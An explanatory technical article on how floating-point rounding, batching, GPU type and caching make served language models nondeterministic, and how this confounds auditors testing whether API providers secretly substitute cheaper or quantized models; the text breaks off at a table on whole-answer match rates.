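# Inference nondeterminism as a confounder in verifying served models

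## What does it mean to verify a served model, and why not just compare outputs?

Most people who use a large language model never have a copy of it. A company, the *provider*, runs the model on its own machines and sells access over the internet through an *endpoint*, which is its interface to one advertised model. The customer sends text to the endpoint and pays for the text that comes back, but nothing in that text proves which model wrote it. Verifying a served model means testing, from outside, whether the endpoint runs the advertised model. Anyone who tries this, such as a customer, researcher, or regulator, is an *auditor*. The auditor is looking for *substitution*, which is serving a different model, or an altered version of the advertised one, under the advertised name without notice.

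An auditor can test a served model by giving it and a trusted copy the same prompt and comparing the answers. But even an unaltered model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Engineers call this inference nondeterminism, where "inference" means running a model after it has been trained. It is a confounder because substituting a different model also produces mismatched answers, so the auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone which of the two caused it.

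### From prompt to token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For a given prompt it computes one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

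$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The serving software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the first token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and software treats a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to always choose the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*. vLLM's *sampling params*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source serving program, defines temperature zero this way. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group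 whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Above temperature zero, the program chooses tokens using pseudorandom numbers, which are the same whenever the generator starts from the same *seed*. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most serving programs use, the Gumbel-Max trick. The program uses the seed to generate a random number $g_i$ for each candidate token, then picks the token with the largest value of $z_i + T g_i$. If the seed is known, the random numbers are too, so the choice depends only on the logits. When $T$ is zero, the random term vanishes and the method becomes greedy decoding.

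Some endpoints return *log probabilities* with the text. These are the logarithms of the token probabilities, −0.41 for the 67% token above and −2.41 for the 9% one. An auditor can learn far more from them than from the token alone, because they show how close the other candidates came. At temperature 1, the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits (here, 2).

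*Quantization* means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 70 gigabytes at 8, so the quantized model needs fewer chips and often runs faster. Rounding the weights shifts the logits a little on nearly every prompt, but the shift can be very hard to notice in use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits.

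### Why an endpoint might serve something else

The most obvious reason for a provider to serve a different model from the one it advertises is to save money. It can bill for a Llama model with 405 billion weights and run the 70-billion one, or run a quantized copy of the 405-billion one. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with *partial substitution*, in which a cheaper model answers some fraction of the requests and the advertised model answers the rest. Substituting on a small fraction of requests still saves money and is much harder to detect than substituting on all of them.

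The temptation is greater for resellers, who choose which of other companies' endpoints to send requests to. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded input prices from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens across 16 endpoints. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three popular unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with the characteristic answers of known models. Zhang and colleagues do not treat a failed check as proof of intent.

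A provider may also switch models to manage load, sending requests to a less busy variant when the advertised model is busy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that providers may use a lighter model at peak hours. Even if the provider means no harm, the customer gets a model they did not ask for.

A provider can also serve the wrong computation by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's own service that went undetected for weeks. It systematically kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Customers did not get the computation they paid for, even though the weights were correct.

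### What an auditor has to work with

Every endpoint returns text, but many do not return log probabilities. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025. Four offered no log probabilities, two gave them only for a single token at each position, and five gave them for the top 5 or top 20 tokens. Chauvin and colleagues later found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities on request.

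An auditor would also like to control the sampling, above all to ask for greedy decoding. In the March 2025 survey every provider allowed at least partial control. That has become less dependable, at least for closed models:

- Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can fail with an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k.
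- According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores custom values for the same three settings. An auditor who asks for temperature zero gets text sampled at the default of 1.0. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to take the settings out of their requests.
- OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for parameters differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

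OpenAI (2023) offered a "best effort" at repeatable sampling with its seed parameter, but no guarantee. A user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has since deprecated the parameter in its older interface and does not offer it in the newer one.

A cooperative provider can supply much stronger evidence. It can disclose the seed it used, or hand over activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between prompt and logits. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model quantized to 4 bits from two tokens of output using a compressed record of activations. But a provider that is cheating has little reason to volunteer any of this. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) objects that many auditing methods assume access that hosted services do not give. In *From Models to Services*,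 Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defenses for hosted models and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own.

To check an endpoint's output, the auditor needs something to compare it with, and most tests require the model's weights. If the developer has published them, the auditor can build a *reference implementation*, a trusted copy of the model with its own software and hardware. The auditor can also *replay* a provider's answer by feeding the finished text through the trusted copy to see what the copy would have computed at each position.

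Closed models do not allow this. An auditor can only compare an endpoint with its own past, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Chauvin and colleagues did this for 189 endpoints, requesting a single token with its log probabilities from each one every hour for more than four months. Such tracking catches changes, but it misses an endpoint that has served the wrong model since the first day, because that endpoint would show no change. Resold closed models are a partial exception, because the auditor can query the developer's official endpoint and the reseller's side by side, as Fang and colleagues do. The auditor must then trust the official endpoint.

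### Verification as a hypothesis test

An auditor has only a limited number of noisy outputs, so deciding whether an endpoint is honest requires a statistical test. The *null hypothesis* is that the endpoint is honest, and the *alternative* is that it is not. The test reduces the outputs to one number, such as the average gap between the endpoint's log probabilities and those of the trusted copy, and flags the endpoint if that number exceeds a *threshold*. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that the test flags an honest endpoint, and *power* is the probability that it flags a dishonest one. Raising the threshold lowers both. Papers often summarize a test across all thresholds by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen sample from a dishonest endpoint scores higher than one from an honest endpoint. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is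 perfect separation.

Other tests report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true. The auditor flags the endpoint when the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 0.05. That level is the false-positive rate if the null correctly describes honest endpoints.

Fang and colleagues treat the false-positive rate as the main safety measure because falsely accusing an honest provider is harmful. A calculation from *API-TAIL*'s results supports this choice. In the hardest of its four main settings, an older release of a model answered 10% of requests in place of the current one. With 200 requests, the test had a power of 0.33 and flagged any given honest endpoint at most 3.5% of the time. If ten of 100 endpoints substituted models in this way, the test would catch about three of them. If the 90 honest endpoints were all flagged at the worst-case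 rate, it would also accuse about three of those, so about half of its accusations would be false.

Papers differ on what counts as an "honest" provider. For Cai and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the endpoint's output distribution equals the advertised model's distribution on every prompt. Taken literally, even a rounding difference violates it. Karvonen and colleagues allow for such differences. Their null is that the provider followed an agreed specification and that any remaining discrepancy is *benign noise*, meaning differences that come only from arithmetic that is equivalent on paper but rounds differently. Zhou and colleagues express the same allowance as a number, requiring that the distance between what the endpoint serves and what the customer contracted for not exceed some $\epsilon$.

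*API-TAIL* goes further with a *composite null*, under which an endpoint is honest if it matches the advertised model in any legitimate configuration. Some of these configurations include a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used. A provider that quietly applies such a penalty is therefore honest by *API-TAIL*'s definition but dishonest by that of Cai and colleagues, even though the weights and text are the same in both cases.

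### Why one comparison does not settle it

Suppose that honest copies of a model did always match, bit for bit. The auditor would ask for greedy decoding, or learn the seed, run the same prompt on the trusted copy and look for any difference at all. One differing token would prove that the provider had departed from the specification. The test would need no threshold, and its false-positive rate would be zero. Partial substitution would take only a little more patience. If a cheaper model answered one request in ten, and its answers always differed from the copy's, 44 requests would expose it with 99% probability. *API-TAIL*, at the same rate of substitution and with 200 requests, had its power of 0.33. (Rounding is not the whole reason for that gap, since *API-TAIL* works from sampled text without a seed.)

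*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that relies on exact matching. Its designers made inference repeatable to the last bit, so that a second party can settle a dispute by rerunning the request and checking that the outputs are identical. Without this repeatability, they write, agreement would become probabilistic, and even a one-bit difference would make it harder to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty.

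Ordinary commercial endpoints don't guarantee reproducible outputs. Rounding differs from one run to the next, and Cai and colleagues found that greedy outputs from commercial endpoints never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models. An auditor who required exact matches would have flagged every endpoint. Every test therefore needs a tolerance, but arithmetic alone doesn't determine how large it should be. *IMMACULATE* (2026) observes that two honest runs can disagree without either being the correct one, so there is no true output to measure the tolerance from.

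Proposals differ in how they set the tolerance. *IMMACULATE* bases it on how far honest runs usually stray from an ideal run in full-precision arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues generate calibration data on trusted hardware, from one deployment or from a pool of several that they deem acceptable. Fang and colleagues query the official endpoint again, count how often its answers differ from its earlier ones, and take a cautious upper bound on that rate. Chauvin and colleagues use the spread of an endpoint's own log probabilities over repeated requests. Each method fixes in advance which differences count as innocent. Honest providers will fail the test if the tolerance is too narrow, and a quantized model will pass if the tolerance is wider than the shift in its logits.

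Researchers disagree about how much nondeterminism undermines verification. In the abstract of its later conference version, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes log-probability methods as "defeated" by nondeterminism in production and turns to secure hardware instead. In the same year, Karvonen and colleagues reported an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens of output. However, their auditor knows the seed, and 4-bit quantization is a coarse change. Without the seed, an auditor looking for a subtler change would find it much harder to distinguish from noise.

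## Why does the same model compute different numbers for the same prompt?

Benign noise comes from rounding in long sums. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds off what does not fit, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds the terms. To turn a prompt into logits, the chip multiplies matrices in dozens of successive layers, and every entry of every product is a sum of many terms, often thousands. Anything that changes the order of those additions shifts the logits a little, even when the weights and the prompt stay the same.

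### Rounding makes order matter

Chips store most of these numbers in *floating-point* formats, which resemble scientific notation: a few significant digits and an exponent. The number of digits is fixed, so the gap between one representable number and the next grows as the numbers get larger. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, trace much of the irreproducibility of language models to bf16, a widely used 16-bit format that keeps only seven bits for the digits after the first. Seven bits are enough for every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 bf16 has only the even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between two neighbours, and the standard rule for ties sends it to 256. So

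$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.$$

Floating-point addition is *non-associative*, meaning that grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. When the chip adds a small enough number to a large one, rounding discards the small number, but adding several small numbers together first can produce a total large enough to affect the result.

Real software usually keeps more digits than this example. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that matrix multiplication kernels commonly hold the running total in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 bits for the digits. They round to bf16 only once the sum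 is complete. In FP32, both orders above give 258. But the order still affects the last digits of an FP32 total, and occasionally those digits determine the final rounding. If one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the kernel stores 256 in the first case and 258 in the second, and the next layer starts from different inputs.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how much extra precision helps. They ran three small open models on three types of Nvidia GPU (the A100, L40S and H100) and compared the gap between the two highest logits at each token. In bf16, this gap differed between two GPUs by a median of 0.063, enough to change the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by 6 or 7%. With all the arithmetic in FP32, the median difference fell below 0.00004, but the GPUs' results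 were still identical to the last bit at no more than 4% of positions.

### Do the additions happen in random order?

A common explanation for why the order changes is that the GPU's many cores work at the same time and finish at slightly different moments. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number and must add it to a shared total. They can use an *atomic add*, which guarantees that every number is counted but not the order in which they are added. Whichever core finishes first adds first, so the rounding differs by chance from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, writing that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum.

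*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes their passage and rejects the explanation. He agrees that atomic adds produce random results, but a *forward pass*, one run of the model from input tokens to logits, usually contains none. There is often enough independent work for each core to compute a whole sum. When there isn't, the kernel can, for example, split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and combine the five results in a fixed order. To test the popular account, He multiplies the same two 2,048 by 2,048 bf16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU. Every result is bitwise identical, even though the cores run concurrently and the arithmetic involves rounding.

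Benchmark scores from another group fit this rebuttal fairly well. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on several *inference engines*, the programs that load a model and answer requests. They sent one request at a time to a single H100, used greedy decoding, and ran each benchmark twelve times. On three of the four benchmarks, SGLang and Ollama each produced exactly the same score in all twelve runs for a given model, and this held for all five models. If core timing routinely changed the sums, some of those scores should have varied between runs.

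The claim in He's post is explicitly limited to the kernels that engines ordinarily use, and there are exceptions. Pape and colleagues found that when two tokens have exactly equal logits, the LMDeploy engine's choice between them depends on a race between parallel threads. Cooper and colleagues describe some matrix-multiplication kernels that combine their partial sums with atomic adds.

### From server load to rounding

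If repeating a computation gives identical bits, the variation that users see must come from something that differs between repetitions. Horace He attributes it to other customers' requests.

First, the load on a server affects how many requests it processes together in a *batch*. Servers batch requests because running a large model for one request at a time would leave most of a GPU idle. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how modern servers admit new requests and release finished ones between tokens. The batch size therefore keeps changing with the traffic.

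Second, the batch size affects how a kernel divides its sums. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on a GPU with two cores. If the batch has one row, the kernel splits it to keep both cores busy and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch has four rows, each core sums whole rows from left to right, computing $((a+b)+c)+d$.

Third, the division changes the rounding. If the row is 256, 1, 1, 1 and each step rounds to bf16, the row adds up to 258 when it is alone in the batch and 256 when it has company. (The exact answer is 259.)

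Matrix multiplication works the same way on a larger scale. The kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 output divided into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU, so a fast kernel will also split the sums inside each tile. Batch size can also change which hardware instruction the kernel uses. Nvidia GPUs have special circuits called *tensor cores* that multiply small blocks of numbers, and different tensor-core instructions may add in different internal orders. An instruction built for blocks of 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so libraries switch to a smaller one. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use the tensor cores.

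Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates the effect with a short script. It fills a 2,048 × 4,096 matrix and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each with evenly spaced numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. It multiplies the first row of the first matrix alone by the second matrix, then multiplies all 2,048 rows at once and takes the first row of the result. The two answers are mathematically equal, but on the GPU they differ by as much as 1,669.25. Running the script again gives the same difference.

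That number is so large because of the inputs. Each output entry is a sum of 4,096 terms, some as large as a million, and the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Their absolute values add up to about two billion, and 1,669 is less than a millionth of that. Real models rarely involve such extreme cancellation, but their result for one row can also depend on how many other rows are processed with it.

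A kernel without that dependence has *batch invariance*: a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the kernel processes with it. Zhao and colleagues write this as a condition on the kernel $F_n$ for batches of size $n$. If request $i$ in batch $X$ is the same as request $j$ in batch $X'$, then

$$F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

for all batch sizes $n$ and $m$ and all positions $i$ and $j$. In the software they examined, the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and softmax fail this condition but meet a weaker one, *position invariance*. Moving a request to another slot in a batch of the same size leaves its result unchanged. For these kernels, what matters is the shape of the batch and not what the other customers wrote.

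The server is therefore deterministic in one sense, since the same set of simultaneous requests gives the same results. Customers can't see or control that set, so the outputs look random to them. The same thing happens on other kinds of chip, according to He.

Removing the dependence on batch size directly tests whether it causes the variation. In He's test of 1,000 completions, the variation disappeared. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a similar trial, in which SGLang's developers ran one prompt through an 8-billion-weight model 50 times at varying batch sizes. They got three or four distinct answers, depending on the kernels, but only one when they used batch-invariant kernels.

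### What still differs when the batch does not

Load explains why an endpoint computes different numbers for the same prompt at different times. An auditor also compares the endpoint with a reference implementation, and the two can produce different numbers even when each is processing only that prompt, because several things besides load change the arithmetic.

**GPU type.** *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. It multiplies matching entries of two 100-by-100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005, and adds up the 10,000 products. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905.

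One reason is that Nvidia's software library selects different kernels for different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications with it in FP32, and none gave identical bits on all three of their GPUs. Some pairs of GPUs gave identical bits on some of the seven, apparently because the library had selected the same kernel for both.

The circuits also differ between chips. Khattak and Mikaitis note in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) that the matrix units in AI chips do not follow IEEE 754, the standard that specifies how floating-point operations round, so the same instruction can give different results on two generations of GPU. These differences are fixed features of each design, so software can imitate them. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to reproduce tensor-core results bit for bit on ordinary processors, for three generations of Nvidia GPU.

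**Engine and library versions.** Different engines use different kernels for the same operation. After setting aside differences in default settings, Pape and colleagues traced the remaining disagreement between engines to such choices. For example, two of their engines accumulate intermediate products in FP32, while others stay in 16 bits. Comparing the engines layer by layer, they found that no single layer caused the disagreement. Small differences built up through the model until the top token changed. A new library version can also change the numbers, but doesn't always. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) found no measurable change between versions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, when they ran an image classifier on one GPU.

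Differences in hardware and software can together change a model's output probabilities substantially. Wimbauer and colleagues asked a 7-billion-weight Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. Three combinations of engine, attention kernel and GPU gave "Yes" a probability of 38%, 50% and 56%. The logit for "No" was 0.5 higher than the logit for "Yes" in the first case, equal to it in the second, and 0.25 lower in the third. These gaps are probably round numbers because the logits were in bf16. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a tiny difference earlier in the model can move a logit by a whole step. This question is unusually sensitive, since the spread of 0.75 is about twelve times the median difference that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs, but an auditor who happened to choose it would see a large discrepancy between honest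 deployments.

**Splitting a model across GPUs.** A large model does not fit on one GPU, and providers often use *tensor parallelism*, which divides each layer's matrices among several. Zhang, Ding and colleagues explain which divisions matter. If each GPU holds some of the columns of a weight matrix, it computes complete sums for its share of the outputs, and nothing changes. In other layers each GPU holds some of the rows. It then has only part of every sum, and the GPUs must add their parts together:

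$$XW = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2 + \dots + X_CW_C,$$

where $C$ is the number of GPUs. The row 256, 1, 1, 1 again shows the consequence. One GPU adding from left to right gets 256, while two GPUs with two numbers each get 258.

Batch-invariant kernels do not remove all of this variation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran the same prompts with fixed seeds in twelve configurations, combining four GPU counts (1, 2, 4 and 8) with three batch sizes. On one of their two mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model gave twelve different outputs per prompt with ordinary kernels and almost eight with batch-invariant kernels. With the batch-invariant kernels, batch size no longer affected the output on one or two GPUs, but the one-GPU output still differed from the two-GPU output. On four or eight GPUs, the output still depended on batch size. This is probably because two partial sums can be added in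 only one way, whereas four can be added in several, and a common method of combining them is neither batch-invariant nor position-invariant, according to Zhao and colleagues.

**Prefill, decode and caching.** A server handles each request in two phases. In *prefill* it processes the prompt's tokens together, and in *decode* it generates the answer one token at a time. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a *KV cache*. In *attention*, each new token combines information from all the earlier tokens through another long sum, and some kernels add the cached part and the new part separately. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which the kernel handles 32 tokens per block. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, the kernel needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks. The numbers are therefore grouped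 differently, which can change the rounding. This directly affects replay, because the provider generated the answer in decode, while the auditor usually runs the whole finished answer through prefill.

Many engines also keep the KV cache from earlier requests and reuse it when a new prompt starts with the same text. This *prefix caching* was on by default in four of the engines that Pape and colleagues tested. When they turned it off, one model answered a net seven more of 198 science questions correctly on the Ollama engine and one fewer on llama.cpp. An auditor who repeats a prompt is especially likely to trigger the cache, so the first response may come from a different calculation than the rest.

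Long prompts add a further complication because engines process them in pieces. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts that arrive at a server with a limit of 8,192 tokens per piece. The first piece contains all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, so where the server splits the second prompt depends on the length of another user's prompt.

**Expert routing.** Many large models are *mixtures of experts*. They have many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small *router* that sends each token to a few of them. A rounding difference in a layer's input usually causes a similarly small difference in its output. But if two experts have nearly equal router scores, the same rounding difference can send the token to another expert, and the chip then multiplies by different weights. Zhang, Ding and colleagues say this makes numerical mismatches much more severe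 in mixtures of experts than in other models.

The scores that Pape and colleagues published are consistent with that. On the three benchmarks mentioned above, LMDeploy's score did not change across twelve runs for any of the three models without experts. For both mixture-of-experts models, it varied on some benchmarks, with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 percentage points, even with one request at a time. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group's tests of causes did not include those two models.

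### Varying noise and constant offsets

Whether an effect changes from one request to the next matters more to an auditor than which of these causes produces it. Load, cache state and the splitting of long prompts all depend on traffic, so they produce noise that varies between requests. The GPU type, engine, number format and number of GPUs stay the same until the provider changes its deployment, so they produce an offset from the reference implementation that persists across requests.

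Averaging over many requests reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't remove a constant offset between endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the log probability of each candidate token fluctuate around a stable average. More requests give a more precise estimate of that average, which also makes any offset easier to detect. Suppose a log probability varies by 0.05 from request to request, and an honest endpoint's average differs from that of the auditor's copy by 0.02. After four requests, the uncertainty in the average is 0.025, too large to reveal the offset. After 400, it is 0.0025, one-eighth of the offset. A test for exact equality would then flag the honest endpoint almost every time, and collecting more data would make this error even more likely.

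The auditor also cannot measure the offset once and subtract it, because the offset is constant only for a given prompt and token. On the next prompt it may be larger or have the opposite sign.

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues showed that these offsets are systematic enough to identify the hardware. They prompted an 8-billion-weight Llama model for random words, collected the logits, and trained a classifier on the bit patterns. The 18 setups combined three GPUs, two number formats and three attention kernels. From 256 requests per setup, the classifier identified the correct setup 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no errors when the format was bf16, and most of its errors were among the setups in FP16, another 16-bit format with three more bits for the digits. In a second test with SGLang on rented GPUs, the setups also included two ways of dividing the model among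 four GPUs, and the classifier was 99% accurate over 16 setups.

On image classifiers, the method could not separate two GPU models with very similar specifications, and it worked only if the batch size matched the one used in training. Because of the batch-size requirement, it is unclear whether the offsets would still be recognizable under changing load.

Wimbauer and colleagues tested whether a model's text output alone can reveal the engine, attention kernel and GPU that produced it. They built 30 systems from four engines, six attention kernels and three GPUs, and sent them prompts designed to expose small numerical differences. At temperature zero, their classifiers identified every component correctly, but each system repeats its answers under those conditions, so the classifier only has to look them up. In a harder test, they trained the classifiers on batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128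 and tested them at 256. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 99%, depending on the model and component, so most of the signal survived the change in batch size. Sampling hid more of the signal. At a temperature of 0.9, the classifiers identified the GPU 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Cooper and colleagues found that hardware affected outputs far more than batching did. When they reran the same prompts on the same GPU with different requests in the batch, the gap between the top two logits was identical to the last bit at 95 to 99% of positions, and at most a quarter of the paired answers differed. Across the three GPUs, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, had at least one pair of differing answers. These two measures are not quite comparable, because the first counts pairs of answers and the second counts problems. The batch size was also fixed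 at 32, so a commercial server whose load varies over the day could well show more variation from batching.

The same experiments also produced a false hardware effect. The Llama 3.2 prompt template inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight gave the model different text. In one comparison, this caused outputs to diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts between GPUs that otherwise agreed, until the group held the date constant.

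A provider can also turn a constant offset into a varying one by serving a model on more than one type of GPU. Chauvin and colleagues point out that successive requests to a commercial endpoint are likely to reach different GPUs. If those GPUs are of two types, the log probabilities will cluster around two averages. An auditor who has calibrated on only one type will then see a shift in part of the traffic, much as if a second model were answering some of the requests.

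## How does a rounding difference become a different answer, and how often?

Most rounding differences don't change the output text. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the token with the highest logit, so a rounding difference matters only if it changes which token that is. Suppose tokens A and B lead with logits of 10.01 and 10.00. If a different order of addition lowers A by 0.006 and raises B by 0.006, the logits become 10.004 and 10.006, and the software picks B. If A had led by a whole point, the software would still have picked A.

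Errors that move both logits equally have no effect either. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the exact condition. If A has the highest logit $z_A$, and $e_i$ is the error in the logit of token $i$, the choice changes when some rival B satisfies

$$e_B - e_A > z_A - z_B.$$

A *token flip* occurs when a rounding difference changes which token the model selects. It usually swaps two tokens with almost equal probabilities. If their logits differ by 0.01, they split their combined probability 50.25% to 49.75%.

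Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is one step in bf16 for logits between 16 and 32, and the second to a gap of almost zero. So a change of a single step probably decided which word the answer used.

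### How often the top two tokens are that close

Cooper and colleagues measured the gap at 2.6 million positions in the output of their three models. The median was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, which is far larger than a rounding difference. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had one below 0.001. For small $x$, the share of positions with a gap below $x$ was close to $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17.

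The median bf16 shift of 0.063 between GPUs puts between 0.4% and 1.1% of positions at risk of flipping. About half of the shifts widen the gap, so roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of tokens should flip. Where answers diverged, the median gap was 0.125.

Batching produces flips at a similar rate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran fixed texts through a Qwen model with half a billion weights, first alone and then in a batch of 32. As a control, they ran each text alone again, and no token changed. In bf16, batching changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 positions, about 1%. They cite rates of 0.3% to 1.3% from *MarginGate* (2026), which tested larger models.

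The number format strongly affects these rates. In the same experiment, FP16 produced 45 flips and FP32 produced none. Bf16 has three fewer fraction bits than FP16, so its steps are $2^3 = 8$ times larger, and its noise was also 8 times larger. FP16 steps are $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ times larger than FP32 steps, but its typical noise was only about 870 times larger (0.0105 versus 0.000012). FP32 steps are so fine that errors accumulated through the model span many of them, whereas the 16-bit formats round away about half of the differences.

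In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) attribute most of this noise to the rounding to 16 bits at the end of each kernel. They found that this rounding contributed more error than the arithmetic inside the kernel in almost every important kernel, except attention. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the error then grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

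Zhu and colleagues think that, for practical purposes, flips stop once numerical error falls below a threshold. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model's chosen answers hardly changed while the error was small, then changed much more often once it passed a certain size. Cooper and colleagues disagree that any threshold is safe, because the share of near-ties shrinks only in proportion to the noise. Ten times less noise means ten times fewer flips, but never zero. Their FP32 runs support this, with up to 0.51% of problems still getting different outputs on different GPUs in five of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The two findings are probably compatible, since a rate of one flip in 100,000 looks like zero on a few thousand exam questions but not over millions of tokens.

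### Sampling with a fixed seed

With a known seed, the Gumbel-Max sampler also comes down to picking the highest score, this time of $z + Tg$. To get the random term $g$ for each token, it draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$g = -\ln(-\ln u).$$

This formula makes each token win with exactly its softmax probability.

Near-ties now occur between the combined scores. Suppose A has a logit of 3 and B a logit of 2, and at temperature 1 the seed produces random terms of 0.20 for A and 1.19 for B. Their scores are 3.20 and 3.19, so an error of 0.02 can flip the token even though the logits differ by 1. With another seed, the same error might not change the token at that position.

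With sampling, a shift can change the token at any position where more than one token has a real chance. When only two do, the probability that a shift changes the draw equals the change in either token's probability. The median shift between GPUs, 0.063, moves a token's probability from 90% to 90.55%, so about one such draw in 180 changes. Under greedy decoding, that token leads by 2.2, so the choice would almost never change.

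Top-k and top-p add another way for the token to change. If a token is at the edge of the permitted group, a tiny rounding difference can remove it before the sampler adds the random terms. The sampler must then pick another token, even if the removed one would have won by a wide margin. Even so, more than 98% of tokens matched when Karvonen and colleagues replayed outputs with the same seed. If the auditor does not know the seed, two honest answers will differ because their random terms differ, and rounding hardly matters to the comparison.

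### From one token to a different answer

After a flip, the model computes every later token from a different text, and the differences are no longer confined to near-ties. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran requests through an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, then again at a load of six requests per second, with 512 tokens of output each. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched throughout. After the first difference, most outputs had almost no further run of matching tokens. (Comparing token by token exaggerates this a little, because one extra word puts everything after it out of line.)

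Small flip rates therefore add up quickly over a long answer. If each token matches with probability $m$, independently of the others, an answer of $L$ tokens matches in full with probability $m^L$:

| Chance that each token matches | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 82% | 37% | 0.005% |
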